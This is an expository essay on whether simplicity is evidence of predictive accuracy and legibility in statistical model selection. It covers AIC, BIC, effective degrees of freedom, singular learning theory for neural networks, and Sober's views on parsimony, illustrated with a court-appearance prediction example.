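# Simplicity as Evidence of Predictive Reliability in Model Selection

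## What simplicity, reliability and legibility mean here

Model selection is the branch of statistics for choosing among rival models of the same data. Statisticians tend to prefer the simpler model, as scientists generally do, and this preference is known as Ockham's razor. People defend it on several grounds, which are easier to distinguish with a concrete choice between models.

Suppose an agency wants to predict which people released before trial will miss their court date, so that it can send them a reminder or a caseworker. It could use a scorecard with five inputs, such as age and the number of court dates missed before. The scorecard assigns points for each input and flags anyone whose total is above a threshold. Or the agency could use a large neural network, a program that turns several hundred inputs into a prediction through layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers.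 Suppose also that the scorecard was right in 70% of past cases and the network in 72%.

Many sensible people would still choose the scorecard. Some would argue that the network's small lead will not last, because a simple model that does nearly as well on old cases will probably do as well or better on new ones. The accuracy claim is that simplicity indicates predictive accuracy, which is a model's average performance on new data from the process that produced the old data. This claim could be true even if the agency saw only the models' flags and could not inspect how either model worked.

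Others would point to the caseworker who receives the flags. She can see from the scorecard that a man's flag rests on two missed dates, find in his file that he was in hospital on both, and set the flag aside. This is an oversight decision, in which a person accepts, overrides, investigates or stops a model's output, or approves the model for use. Legibility here means the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from inputs to output. The oversight claim is that legibility makes outputs more trustworthy for oversight decisions.

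Either claim can be true without the other. The scorecard might be less accurate than the network, wrong in 30 cases out of 100 against the network's 28, and the agency might still do better with it. If the caseworker corrects at least three more errors than she introduces, she and the scorecard together will make fewer errors than the network alone. If she introduces more errors than she corrects, legibility has made the decisions worse.

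### Fitting, overfitting and testing

A small curve-fitting exercise introduces most of the terms. Measurements at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gave y values of 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. The exercise is to hide the last measurement and predict it from the other four.

A model family is a set of hypotheses with the same form and some numbers left blank, such as all the straight lines y = a + bx. The blanks, here a and b, are its parameters. Fitting means using data to fill them in, and the resulting line is the fitted model, which makes the predictions. The usual rule, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared misses. For the four visible points, that line is y = 0.5 + 0.8x, which misses every point, by 0.6 on average. This average miss on the data used for fitting is the training error.

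Cubic curves, y = a + bx + cx² + dx³, have four parameters, enough to pass through four points exactly, so the best cubic has zero training error on four points. The best cubic fits at least as well as the best straight line whatever the data are, because every line is a cubic with c and d set to zero. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* makes the same observation about parabolas and lines.

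At the held-out fifth point, the line predicted 4.5, the cubic predicted 15, and the measurement was 5. The cubic reproduces the dip in the data between x = 2 and x = 3, then climbs steeply. If the dip was only measurement noise, the cubic has overfitted, meaning it fits chance features of the sample and predicts new data less accurately as a result. The generalization gap is the difference between a fitted model's training error and its expected error on new data.

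Hiding a point and then predicting it is a small held-out test. The agency's comparison is also a held-out test if the agency kept those past cases out of the fitting. If it did not, it can learn very little from comparing 72 with 70, for the same reason that we learned little about the cubic from its training error of zero.

One hidden point is a weak test, though, so cross-validation repeats it. It hides each of the five points in turn, fits the model to the other four, and averages the size of the misses. Lines miss by about 0.7 on average and cubics by about 5.3. Most of the cubics' error comes at the two ends, where the curve has data on only one side. This result doesn't make lines good models in general. If the measurements had come from a process with a real bend in it, no line could have followed the bend, however many points were collected. Statisticians call this failure underfitting.

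Simplicity can be useful evidence of accuracy even when the agency can estimate accuracy directly by cross-validation. Direct tests are often weak. On 500 held-out cases, a lead of two percentage points amounts to ten cases, which could easily be luck, so any further evidence helps. *Theory as data compression* (2026), a paper on model selection in economics, also argues that cross-validation can mislead when the rival models differ mainly in flexibility, because it doesn't measure complexity. Both reasons assume that we know what "simple" means.

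### Three senses of "simple"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten ways in which one theory may count as simpler than another, such as positing fewer causes or needing fewer auxiliary assumptions. Writers often call any of these kinds of simplicity "parsimony" when they use it as a reason to prefer a hypothesis. Three senses matter most in choosing between predictive models. A model may have few parameters, it may belong to a family with low capacity, meaning one that can fit only a few different patterns of data, or it may be legible once fitted. The scorecard is simple in all three senses, which makes them easy to confuse.

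Counting parameters is the quickest check, but the count can be badly wrong about a model's capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the sine curves y = sin(αx). This family has a single parameter, but its capacity is infinite on the standard measure from learning theory. When α is large enough, the wave oscillates so fast that it can produce any pattern of highs and lows at suitably placed points. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) sets out a way to fit any dataset with one parameter, though that parameter may run to tens of thousands of digits. The digits in effect encode the data, and nobody could read the model's behaviour off them.

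Equal parameter counts can also mislead. *Beyond linear regression* (2022), a paper on models in neuroscience, points out that a linear and a nonlinear model with the same number of parameters count as equally complex by this measure, although the nonlinear one can often express far more. *Theory as data compression* reports that this problem affected AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalize a model family for each parameter. They gave expected utility theory and a rival theory the same penalty, so only fit could decide between them, and they failed to identify expected utility theory when it was the true model.

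The count itself is also partly arbitrary. A circle of radius a has the equation x² + y² = a² in ordinary coordinates and r = a in polar ones, and the second looks much simpler although the two are equivalent. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that "prefer the simpler model" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a language in which to measure simplicity. They consider capacity the sturdier notion. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that a model with more capacity, meaning one that can fit more patterns well, has a greater risk of overfitting.

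A model family can have low capacity even if its models are not legible. Suppose a vendor offers the agency two finished networks, which it may choose between but not retrain. This family has tiny capacity because two fixed models can match very few patterns, but each network contains millions of numbers that no caseworker can follow. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a low-capacity family can consist entirely of individually complex models, because capacity is a property of the family, not of each model. Secrecy can also make a model opaque to the caseworker, however short its formula, as when a vendor sells a five-input scorecard but will not disclose the points.

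A model can also be legible without having low capacity. Suppose each of the five inputs takes four values, and the caseworker has a table with a row for each of the 1,024 combinations. Each row shows what share of people with that combination missed their date in the past. Anyone can look up a row and see where the number came from. But the table has 1,024 parameters. With only 2,000 past cases to fill it, each row is based on about two people on average, so the table will overfit badly.

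Readers may misunderstand even a model that is simple in every sense, without realizing it. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, call parsimony an unreliable proxy for interpretability and cite a study in which academic economists drew faulty inferences from a one-variable linear regression and failed to notice. This matters for the oversight claim, which depends on people correctly understanding the model.

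So an argument about one sense of "simple" does not apply to another without further justification. The agency can't use a proof that low capacity limits overfitting to justify wanting a readable model, or expect a model to be accurate just because the caseworker needs to read it.

### Evidence and convenience

The scorecard has other advantages that are irrelevant to both claims. It costs almost nothing to run, it fits on a sheet of paper, and a new caseworker can memorise it in a morning. An agency with a small budget may reasonably choose it for these conveniences, but they give no reason to expect its predictions to be correct.

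Philosophers make the same distinction for scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates an epistemic principle, that it is rational to believe the simpler of two theories, from a methodological one, that it is rational to adopt the simpler as a working theory. Ease of use can support the methodological principle, but the epistemic one needs some link between simplicity and the way things are. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, grants that people find simple theories beautiful and easy to understand, but argues that this does not show why simplicity is relevant to truth.

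Ease of testing is harder to classify. The philosopher Karl Popper held that simpler hypotheses are easier to falsify. Three points can refute the hypothesis that x and y lie on a straight line, whereas refuting a parabola takes at least four. It therefore takes less data to refute a simple hypothesis if it is false, which is a real advantage. Until someone runs the test, however, being easy to refute is not evidence that a hypothesis is true or false. And this way of counting points no longer works once measurements contain noise, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The four points above do not lie on a line, but no one would reject a linear relationship for that reason alone.

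Simplicity could be evidence that a model is probably true or that it predicts accurately. The philosopher Malcolm Forster, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the two and thinks that scientists mostly care about accuracy. A straight line can be the best available predictor of a slightly curved relationship when the sample is too small to estimate the curve reliably. Similarly, an agency can adopt the scorecard because its simplicity is evidence of accuracy, without believing that five things cause people to miss court.

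Earlier defenders of the razor were concerned with truth, and often with theology. William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century philosopher, wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*, the better-known slogan about not multiplying entities appears nowhere in his texts, and his razor was a reason not to assert that unneeded entities exist, but not a reason to deny that they do. Isaac Newton's first rule of reasoning, in the *Principia*, admits no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain the appearances, and he supported it by writing that "Nature is pleased with simplicity". In the twentieth century the discussion moved to statistics. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that simpler equations deserve a higher prior probability, which is the credence given to a hypothesis before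 seeing the data. Popper objected that every line is also a parabola with its squared term set to zero, so the family of lines cannot be more probable than the family of parabolas. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike shifted the target from truth to prediction with the formula behind AIC, which estimates a family's predictive accuracy from its fit and its number of adjustable parameters.

### What kind of evidence bears on each claim

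The agency can use theorems to work out what follows if its cases meet certain conditions, chiefly that new cases come from the same process as the old ones, but not to check whether its cases meet them. Philosophical argument bears on the prior question of whether simplicity carries evidential weight of its own or stands in for some other fact about the problem. Experiments on learning algorithms can refute general rules. For example, a single model family that has far more parameters than data points and still predicts well refutes the rule that such families must overfit. Comparisons on real prediction tasks can show how much accuracy, if any, a short scorecard gives up. Checking whether that result holds in a new courthouse or a different population requires data from after the change.

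The oversight claim, unlike the accuracy claim, needs evidence from people using the models. Case reports can show that someone once found a dangerous fault by reading a model, or read the model and missed the fault, but not how often either happens. Measuring that requires experiments in which some participants get a legible model and others get an opaque one, and researchers count the errors each group corrects and introduces.

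## Akaike's theorem: how a penalty for parameters estimates predictive accuracy

The cubic in the curve-fitting exercise had a training error of zero but missed the held-out point by ten. Training error tends to underestimate prediction error, and the gap grows with the number of parameters. Akaike's theorem gives the average size of this gap, which under fairly strict conditions depends only on the family's number of parameters. We can then estimate how well a family will predict by adding a fixed penalty per parameter to its training error, without holding back any data.

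Linear regression already had such a penalty, Colin Mallows's Cp statistic. The statistician Jan de Leeuw recalls that Cp seemed to work well but was too limited for the more complicated models researchers had begun to fit. Akaike's version applies to any family that assigns probabilities to data. Regression is still the easiest place to see where the penalty comes from.

### The derivation for least squares

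Suppose someone measures the same quantity n times, and each measurement is the true value plus independent noise with mean zero and variance s². She fits the model family y = a, which has one parameter, by setting a to the average of the n measurements, and she uses that average to predict later ones.

If she knew the true value and used it to predict, her squared errors would total ns² on average, whether on the n old measurements or on n new ones. The sample average has a lower expected total on the old measurements, (n − 1)s², because least squares picks the constant that fits them best. This is why we divide by n − 1 when estimating a variance. On new measurements, the sample average's distance from the true value adds to the error. The square of that distance averages s²/n, which adds s² over n predictions and brings the expected total to (n + 1)s². Fitting one number therefore lowers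 the expected total on the old data by s² and raises it on new data by the same amount.

The n noise terms form a vector in n-dimensional space, with an expected squared length of s² in each direction. In a family with k parameters, such as the lines or the cubics, where each parameter multiplies a fixed function of the input, changing the parameters can move the n predictions in only k independent directions. Least squares matches the predictions to the data in those k directions, including the noise. Noise remains in the other n − k directions, so the expected training error is (n − k)s². For new outcomes at the same inputs, the expected error is ns² + ks², where ns² comes from the fresh noise and ks² from the old noise that was fitted into the predictions.

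If the family does not contain the true curve, both totals also include a misfit, B. This is the sum of squared gaps, over the n inputs, between the true curve and the member of the family that comes closest to it. So:

- expected training error = (n − k)s² + B
- expected error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs = (n + k)s² + B

B is the same in both, so their difference is 2ks². If s² is known, adding 2ks² to the training error gives an estimate that is right on average, even without knowing the true curve or how far the family is from it. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give the same correction per data point, 2s²k/n, and point out that it is exact for least squares, so it doesn't require a large sample or bell-shaped noise.

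### When a false family predicts better than a true one

When n is 20 and s² is 1, a ten-parameter family that contains the true curve has an expected error of 30 on fresh outcomes, of which 20 is noise that no model could predict. A straight line has an expected error of 22 + B, so it predicts better on average whenever B is below 8, even though it is false.

Training error alone would be misleading here, because its expected value is 18 + B for the line and 10 for the ten-parameter family, so the larger family looks better on average whatever B is. Adding 2ks², which is 4 for the line and 20 for the larger family, gives 22 + B and 30 again.

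The threshold is 8 because the larger family has eight more parameters to estimate, and each adds s² to the expected error. That addition stays the same as data accumulate, but the misfit grows because every further point adds its own gap between the line and the true curve. If B is 5 at 20 points, the line has the lower expected error, 27 against 30. With 200 points spread over the same range, B is about 50 and the line has the higher expected error, 252 against 210. An agency that found a small family best on its first 2,000 cases should check again at 20,000.

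Less noise also weakens the case for the line. If s² is 0.25, the line predicts better only when B is below 2. With no noise, the penalty vanishes, and every family that contains the truth recovers it exactly, given enough points to fix its parameters. Any misfit then counts against the line. Because the penalty corrects only for fitting noise, Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, warns against extending the result to choices such as the one between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy, where noise was not the essential difficulty.

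### The general form

Squared error with a constant noise variance does not suit the agency's problem, where each outcome is a yes or a no. Akaike worked with likelihood instead, the probability that a model gives to the observed data. Fitting then means choosing the parameters that make this probability highest. If L is that highest likelihood, the corrected score is log L − k, where log is the natural logarithm and higher is better. Statisticians usually multiply it by −2:

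AIC = −2 log L + 2k

Lower scores are now better. When the noise is normal (bell-shaped) with known variance s², −2 log L is the squared error divided by s², plus a constant that is the same for every family. AIC then makes the same correction as in least squares, measured in units of s².

Norton considers a coin tossed 100 times. One model has no parameters and sets the chance of heads at 1/2. The other is a family of models with one parameter, the chance of heads, which is fitted to the observed share of heads. Suppose the coin is fair but lands heads 42 times. The fitted chance of 0.42 gives these tosses a log-likelihood of −68.03, and the true chance of 1/2 gives them −69.31, so the false value fits better. If another 100 tosses give 55 heads, the true chance again gives −69.31, but 0.42 gives −72.23.

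On average over all possible runs, the log-likelihood of the fitted chance is half a unit higher than that of the true chance on the tosses used to fit it, and half a unit lower on new tosses. Together, these differences give a penalty of one for one parameter. Cavanaugh and Neath (2019), in *The Akaike information criterion*, prove the general version for k parameters, in which each difference is k on the −2 log L scale. Their proof relies on the problem behaving like least squares in large samples, where the log-likelihood is almost exactly quadratic in the parameters near its peak and the fitted parameters are approximately normally distributed around the true ones.

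In the coin example, the model with no parameters has the better score when the number of heads is between 43 and 57. With a fair coin, the number of heads falls outside that range about 13% of the time, and anyone choosing by AIC will then adopt a needless parameter.

### BIC and its different aim

In 1978 Gideon Schwarz proposed the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which has the same term for fit and a larger penalty:

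BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Since log n exceeds 2 once there are eight data points, BIC penalizes parameters more heavily than AIC in all but the smallest samples.

The log n arises from ranking families by posterior probability, the credence each deserves given the data, rather than by predictive accuracy. Schwarz's derivation gives the families equal prior credence, so the ranking depends on the probability of the data averaged over each family's members. A family with many parameters has many members that fit badly, which lowers the average. With n data points, the values of a parameter that fit nearly as well as the best one occupy a share of its range proportional to 1/√n. Each parameter therefore multiplies the average by roughly 1/√n, and −2 times the logarithm of 1/√n is log n.

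In *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, Sober (2002) stresses that AIC estimates how well the best-fitting member of a family will predict new data, whereas BIC estimates how well the family's members fit the present data on average. Akaike proved that AIC is an unbiased estimator of predictive accuracy, so BIC must be a biased estimator of it, though Sober adds that BIC might still be a good one.

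The scores can rank models differently on the same data. Suppose that a line and a parabola are fitted to 200 points with a known noise variance of 1, and that their total squared errors are 202 and 198. Because the noise variance is known, the squared error can replace −2 log L.

| Family | k | Squared error | AIC-type score (error + 2k) | BIC-type score (error + k log 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
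| Line | 2 | 202 | 206 | 212.6 |
| Parabola | 3 | 198 | 204 | 213.9 |

The third parameter reduces the error by 4. The penalty for adding it is 2 under AIC and 5.3 under BIC, so the parabola has the lower AIC and the line has the lower BIC. The AIC scores, 206 for the line and 204 for the parabola, estimate the total squared error on 200 fresh outcomes and differ by about 1%. The BIC gap of 1.3 makes the line about twice as probable as the parabola if the two were equally probable beforehand. Neither difference is decisive. Cavanaugh and Neath report a common rule of thumb that any family within two units of the lowest AIC remains a viable candidate, which would include the line.

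The difference in aim is clearer in larger samples. Suppose the true relationship is exactly a straight line and the noise is normal. Someone using AIC to choose between a line and a parabola will wrongly pick the parabola about 16% of the time, however large the sample. With BIC the error rate is about 2% at 200 points and keeps falling towards zero as the sample grows, a property called consistency. Consistency matters only if one of the candidates is the true family. If the truth is more complicated than every candidate, AIC has the advantage, because in large samples it leads to the candidate that predicts best, a property called asymptotic efficiency. Cavanaugh and Neath therefore recommend AIC for prediction and BIC for identifying the most important factors. The agency wants predictions, and whether people come to court surely depends on more than any of its candidate families includes,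 so AIC suits its purpose better.

### What the theorem assumes

The correction is right on average over all the samples the process might have produced, but it can be wrong in any one of them. In the 20-point example with B at 5, the line is the better predictor by 27 to 30, yet if the noise is normal, the corrected score will still favour the ten-parameter family in about a quarter of samples. Comparing many families makes this problem worse, because the lowest of many scores is likely to be low partly by chance.

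The derivation also assumes that the new data come from the same process as the old, so it doesn't cover distribution shifts, such as when a court starts texting reminders.

The general proof requires the family to contain the true process, though the proof for least squares with known noise does not. This requirement is awkward because the method is used to compare families that are mostly false. In 1976 Kei Takeuchi removed it by deriving a penalty that replaces k with a quantity estimated from the data. Cavanaugh and Neath doubt that Takeuchi's version helps much in practice. The estimated penalty can vary a lot, and a family that leaves out something important usually fits so badly that an error in its penalty won't change the ranking.

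In practice, AIC can be unreliable when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. The 2ks² correction is exact for any sample size n, but only if the noise variance s² is known, which is rare. When s² has to be estimated from the same data, a family with many parameters fits much of the noise, so the estimate is too low. According to Cavanaugh and Neath, a penalty of 2k is often far too low once k is around half of n, and AIC may then favour families that are much too large.

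A corrected score, AICc, fixes this for linear regression with normal noise. Its penalty is 2kn/(n − k − 1), where k now includes the noise variance. With 20 data points, the penalty rises only from AIC's 6 to 7.5 for a line (k = 3), but from 22 to 55 for a family with ten coefficients (k = 11). The two penalties converge as n grows, and Cavanaugh and Neath suggest using AICc routinely for the kinds of model for which it has been derived.

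### Old inputs and new inputs

The derivation above was for predicting fresh outcomes at the same inputs. That suits a laboratory that will repeat an experiment at the same settings. But the agency will meet people whose combinations of age and court history are not in its files, so it needs to know the error at new inputs.

Rosset and Tibshirani prove that, for least squares, the error at new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the old is never smaller on average than the error at the old inputs. The size of the gap depends on the inputs. Suppose they are normally distributed around zero, the regression has no constant term, and the family contains the truth. Estimating the parameters then adds s²k/(n − k − 1) to the expected error of each prediction, compared with s²k/n at the old inputs. With 20 data points and s² = 1, a regression on two inputs has an expected total error of 22.4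 on 20 new cases, compared with 22 at the old inputs. For a regression on ten inputs, the expected total error is 42.2, compared with 30.

So AIC's penalty is too small for the agency's purpose, especially for the larger family, and the case for the smaller family is stronger here than Akaike's formula suggests. The cubic's wild prediction at x = 5, beyond the points used to fit it, was an extreme example. However, Rosset and Tibshirani found that in ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, predictions vary less at new inputs than at old ones when the shrinkage is heavy.

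Cross-validation avoids this difficulty because holding out a data point also holds out its input. Rosset and Tibshirani describe the leave-one-out version as an almost unbiased estimate of the error at new inputs. The slight bias arises because each fit uses one point fewer than the final model will. They add that the estimate can vary a good deal from sample to sample. In 1977, the statistician Mervyn Stone showed that leave-one-out cross-validation and AIC choose the same model in large samples.

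### Counting the parameters a fit has really used

Norton shows that the penalty is easy to cheat. Someone could fit a two-parameter family, note the best value of the second parameter, and then present a one-parameter family with that value built in. The new family fits equally well and has a smaller penalty, so it always gets the better AIC. People do something similar without meaning to cheat. If an agency searches several hundred inputs for the five that best predict missed dates and then counts only five parameters, the penalty doesn't account for the search.

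Bradley Efron's definition of effective degrees of freedom catches both. If we collected the outcomes repeatedly at the same inputs and refitted the model each time, we could measure how closely each data point's outcome and fitted value move together, which is their covariance. The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these covariances divided by s². For ordinary least squares with k parameters, this equals k. Norton's disguised family has two effective degrees of freedom, because the built-in value would have been different with different data.

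Efron also proved that training error is lower than the error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs by 2s² times this count. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the result holds for any method of fitting. By Efron's count, a curve from the family y = sin(αx) that passes through all n outcomes has used n parameters, although the family has only one.

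Efron's count is also limited, because it equals exactly n for every model that fits its data perfectly, whether the model runs smoothly between the points or swings wildly. It therefore cannot distinguish the smooth models that predict well from the rest.

Patil and colleagues propose replacing Efron's count with one based on the gap between a model's training error and its error at new inputs. Their count is the number of parameters an ordinary least-squares regression would need to produce the same gap. In one illustration, they fitted regressions with between 1 and 300 features to 100 data points. Efron's count rose to 100 and stayed there, while the new count fell again once there were more than 100 features. The regression that predicted best had more features than data points but a fairly low new count.

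Patil and colleagues calculate the count from an estimate of prediction error, so a model's simplicity by this measure is not independent evidence of its accuracy. The count is still useful for describing and comparing models, and it shows how misleading the raw number of parameters can be.

### Why the theorem fails for neural networks

Akaike's proof assumes that the fitted parameters scatter around a single true setting. A family is called regular if it meets this condition and every small change in its parameters detectably changes its predictions. Lines and cubics are regular, given enough distinct inputs. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that most classical results assume a regular model, and that layered neural networks are not regular. Statisticians call non-regular families singular.

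A network with a single unit shows the problem. Let y = a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped curve through zero, and suppose that y is actually just noise around zero, unrelated to x. The predictions are then right whenever a or b is zero, so the correct settings form a cross, and the fitted values have no single point to scatter around. Where the arms of the cross meet, the log-likelihood is not approximately quadratic. Both large-sample results behind the penalty of k therefore fail here. Larger networks have many instances of this problem. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) calls them highly singular because many different settings of the weights usually compute the same function.

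BIC fails for the same reason, and its repair is easier to see. The log n in its penalty came from the share of parameter settings that fit nearly as well as the best. In general, the share whose expected error is within a small ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ. Sumio Watanabe built a theory of singular models around this exponent, which is called the learning coefficient. In a regular family with k parameters, λ is k/2, so 2λ gives the effective number of parameters. In the one-unit example, λ is only 1/2, because settings near the cross take up far more room than settings near a point would. The family therefore has an effective count of one, although it has two parameters. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is based on λ, so it remains correct when a model is singular.

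Watanabe's counterpart to AIC is the widely applicable information criterion, WAIC, published in 2010. It applies to Bayesian fitting, which keeps every setting of the parameters, weights each by its posterior probability, and averages their predictions. For each data point, WAIC takes the log of the average probability given to that point and subtracts a penalty for how much the point's log-probability varies across the weighted settings. In a large sample from a regular family, these penalties add up to about k, which matches Akaike's penalty. In a singular family, the total depends on the family's shape, and it can be calculated without counting parameters. Watanabe proved that WAIC agrees in large samples with Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation, and *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) works out how WAIC is related to WBIC, his other criterion.

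WAIC restores Akaike's result, but it estimates the accuracy of predictions averaged over many settings of a network's weights, whereas training normally produces a single setting. Calculating WAIC requires a representative sample of settings from the posterior, which is very hard to get with millions of weights. The theory also assumes that the data points are independent draws from one process, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) makes explicit.

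Recent work on the learning coefficient is still far from covering the agency's network. The paper cited above obtains exact values for models with two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only an upper bound for three-layer networks, and cites earlier exact results for deep networks whose units are all linear. For deep networks of the usual kind, researchers estimate a local version of the coefficient around the trained weights. *Upper Bounds* reports that these estimates reflect differences in effective complexity between networks trained in different ways. That makes them a better measure than the raw parameter count, but the agency still could not add them to a training error as a correction.

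The agency does not need a penalty for parameters if its figures of 70% and 72% come from held-out cases. Held-out scores already account for overfitting, so penalizing the network for its millions of parameters would correct for it twice. Akaike's theorem applies to the comparison only if the 72% is a training score. In that case the network's lead is probably inflated, but the agency cannot use the parameter count to estimate by how much, because the network is singular and has far more parameters than the agency has cases.

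## Sober's case for parsimony, his critique of a universal razor, and the replies

Akaike's theorem justifies penalising a model for its parameters, but only for problems with random noise, a regular family of models, and new cases from the same process as the old. Many philosophers have wanted a more general version of Ockham's razor, ideally one that favours the simpler theory in any subject. Elliott Sober defended such a rule in the 1970s and later became one of its best-known critics. He now holds that simplicity is evidence only when the details of a problem make it relevant, and some of his critics doubt that he has established even that.

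### From one razor to many

In his first book, *Simplicity* (1975), Sober measured a theory's simplicity by its informativeness. The less we have to add to a theory to answer the questions that interest us, the simpler it is. By this measure, "y is a linear function of x" is simpler than "y is a quadratic function of x", because two exact measurements are enough to determine y for every x if the function is linear, whereas a quadratic needs three. Velasco (2018), in a review of Sober's *Ockham's Razors*, calls this a global view, because simplicity means the same thing in every science and always counts in a theory's favour.

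Sober had given up the global view by 1988, when he published *Reconstructing the Past*, a book on how biologists infer evolutionary trees. One popular method, cladistic parsimony, picks the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Suppose two species share a trait that their distant ancestors lacked. If the species are closely related, the trait need only have arisen once, but if they are distantly related, it may have had to arise twice. Preferring the single origin makes sense when the trait rarely arises, but a shared trait is weak evidence of kinship when it arises easily.

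So the value of counting changes depends on how evolution worked in each case. Sober (2012), in *Elliott Sober Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, explains that under some models of evolution, parsimony ranks trees in the same order as likelihood, the probability that each tree gives to the data. Under other models the two rankings differ, and biologists often have data sets for which parsimony and likelihood pick different trees.

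In a 1990 paper, "Let's Razor Ockham's Razor", he went further and suggested that scientists might drop the razor altogether. If the tree with fewer changes also has the higher likelihood, the likelihood is reason enough to prefer it. If it doesn't, having fewer changes is no reason to prefer it. *Ockham's Razors* (2015) keeps this reasoning but withdraws the suggestion. Sober now argues that parsimony can be relevant evidence without being valued for its own sake, much as a fever is evidence of infection.

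A universal razor would also need an agreed way to tell which of two theories is simpler. Psychologists disagree about whether chimpanzees can represent what other chimpanzees see and know. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk object that such mind-reading adds an unnecessary step between what a chimpanzee sees and what it expects others to do. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call answer that one ability explains the results of many different experiments. Sober counts adjustable parameters, which makes mind-reading the less parsimonious hypothesis, and he treats its unifying power as a separate virtue. Velasco thinks it would be just as natural to say that two kinds of simplicity conflict here. Preferring the simpler theory doesn't settle the dispute on either description, and Sober proposes a new kind of experiment.

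### Two identical essays

Sober thinks simplicity can be evidence in at least two ways, which he calls parsimony paradigms. One relies on the law of likelihood, under which data favour one hypothesis over another if the first gives the data a higher probability.

Sober gives the example of a teacher who receives two identical essays. The students may have copied from one source or worked separately. A single source is the simpler explanation, and it also makes the match much less surprising. Suppose the teacher knows that both essays came from a website with 1,000 essays on the topic. A match was certain if the students shared one download, but had only a 1 in 1,000 chance if each picked an essay at random. The match therefore favours the shared download by 1,000 to 1.

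The teacher doesn't have to believe that single sources are generally more common than separate ones. If she gave the shared download a probability of 1% beforehand, the match should raise it to about 91%. If she gave it one in a million, the match should raise it only to about one in a thousand, although it favours the shared download just as strongly. The law of likelihood determines which hypothesis the evidence favours and how strongly, but not what she should believe.

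Building on work by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, Sober sets out conditions under which a common cause has the higher likelihood. A small version of the calculation shows what the conditions do. Suppose a cause is present with probability c. Each of two events has probability a if its cause is present and b if it is absent. The probability that both events occur is:

- with one shared cause: ca² + (1 − c)b²
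- with two separate, independent causes: (ca + (1 − c)b)²

The pair's probability is larger under a shared cause than under separate causes by c(1 − c)(a − b)². If c is 0.5, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the probability is 0.41 under a shared cause and 0.25 under separate causes.

If the first event happens and the second doesn't, the shared cause gives this outcome a probability of only 0.09, while separate causes again give it 0.25. So two very different essays would be evidence for two sources over the simpler hypothesis of one. The calculation also assumes that the two events are independent once we know whether the shared cause is present, and that separate causes don't influence each other. If the teacher had written a model answer on the board, two students could produce identical essays without sharing a download.

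### Why the simpler family need not be the more probable one

The other paradigm is model selection, where simplicity and likelihood conflict. The best cubic always gives the data at least as high a likelihood as the best line, so likelihood alone cannot justify choosing the line. Sober argues that simplicity matters here because the number of adjustable parameters helps us estimate how accurately a family of models will predict.

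Steel (2016), in another review of *Ockham's Razors*, stresses that neither paradigm assumes that the world is simple or that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Newton could appeal to the idea that nature is pleased with simplicity, but Sober wants an argument that works without that premise. For nested families, where one contains the other, he agrees with Popper that the simpler one cannot be more likely to be true.

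Popper pointed out that every line is also a parabola, so a true line belongs to both families. Suppose someone assigns probability 0.7 to the truth being a line, 0.2 to its being a parabola with a real bend, and 0.1 to anything else. The family of parabolas then has probability 0.9. New data may change all three numbers, but the probability of the parabolas will always equal that of the lines plus that of the parabolas with a real bend, so the family of lines can never be more probable than the family of parabolas.

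An obvious response is to remove the overlap and compare lines with bent parabolas only, and then the line comes out ahead by 0.7 to 0.2. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (Fatollahi and Alishahi, 2022) reports that Forster and Sober considered this move and rejected it because it changes the question, which was why scientists prefer lines to the whole family of parabolas, lines included. That seems a little harsh, since someone who asks whether a drug's effect levels off at high doses does want to know whether there is a bend. But the 0.7 still needs a justification. A physical theory might supply one by implying that a relationship is exactly linear, but nobody has such a theory about missed court dates.

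Judging families by predictive accuracy avoids the problem, because a family can predict better than another that is more likely to contain the truth. In the earlier example with 20 data points, the straight line was certainly false, yet it predicted better on average than a ten-parameter family that contained the truth. Sober can therefore recommend the line without claiming that it is probably true.

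### Copernicus and the price of a circle

Malcolm Forster and Sober introduced philosophers to Akaike's theorem in a 1994 paper on how to tell when a simpler theory will predict better. Their most ambitious example was the choice between Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy and Ptolemy's earth-centred one. They assigned seven circles to the Copernican system and twelve to the Ptolemaic, with four adjustable parameters for each circle.

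Simplified versions of the two systems illustrate how such an argument would go. The Copernican version has seven circles, one for each of the six planets then known, including the earth, and one for the moon. The Ptolemaic version has twelve, one for the sun, one for the moon, and two for each of the five planets other than the earth, because each planet's second circle has to reproduce the effect of the earth's motion. If each circle has four adjustable parameters, the five extra circles add 20 parameters. AIC subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter, so the Ptolemaic family scores better only if its best member makes the data more than e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as probable as the best member of the Copernican family does.

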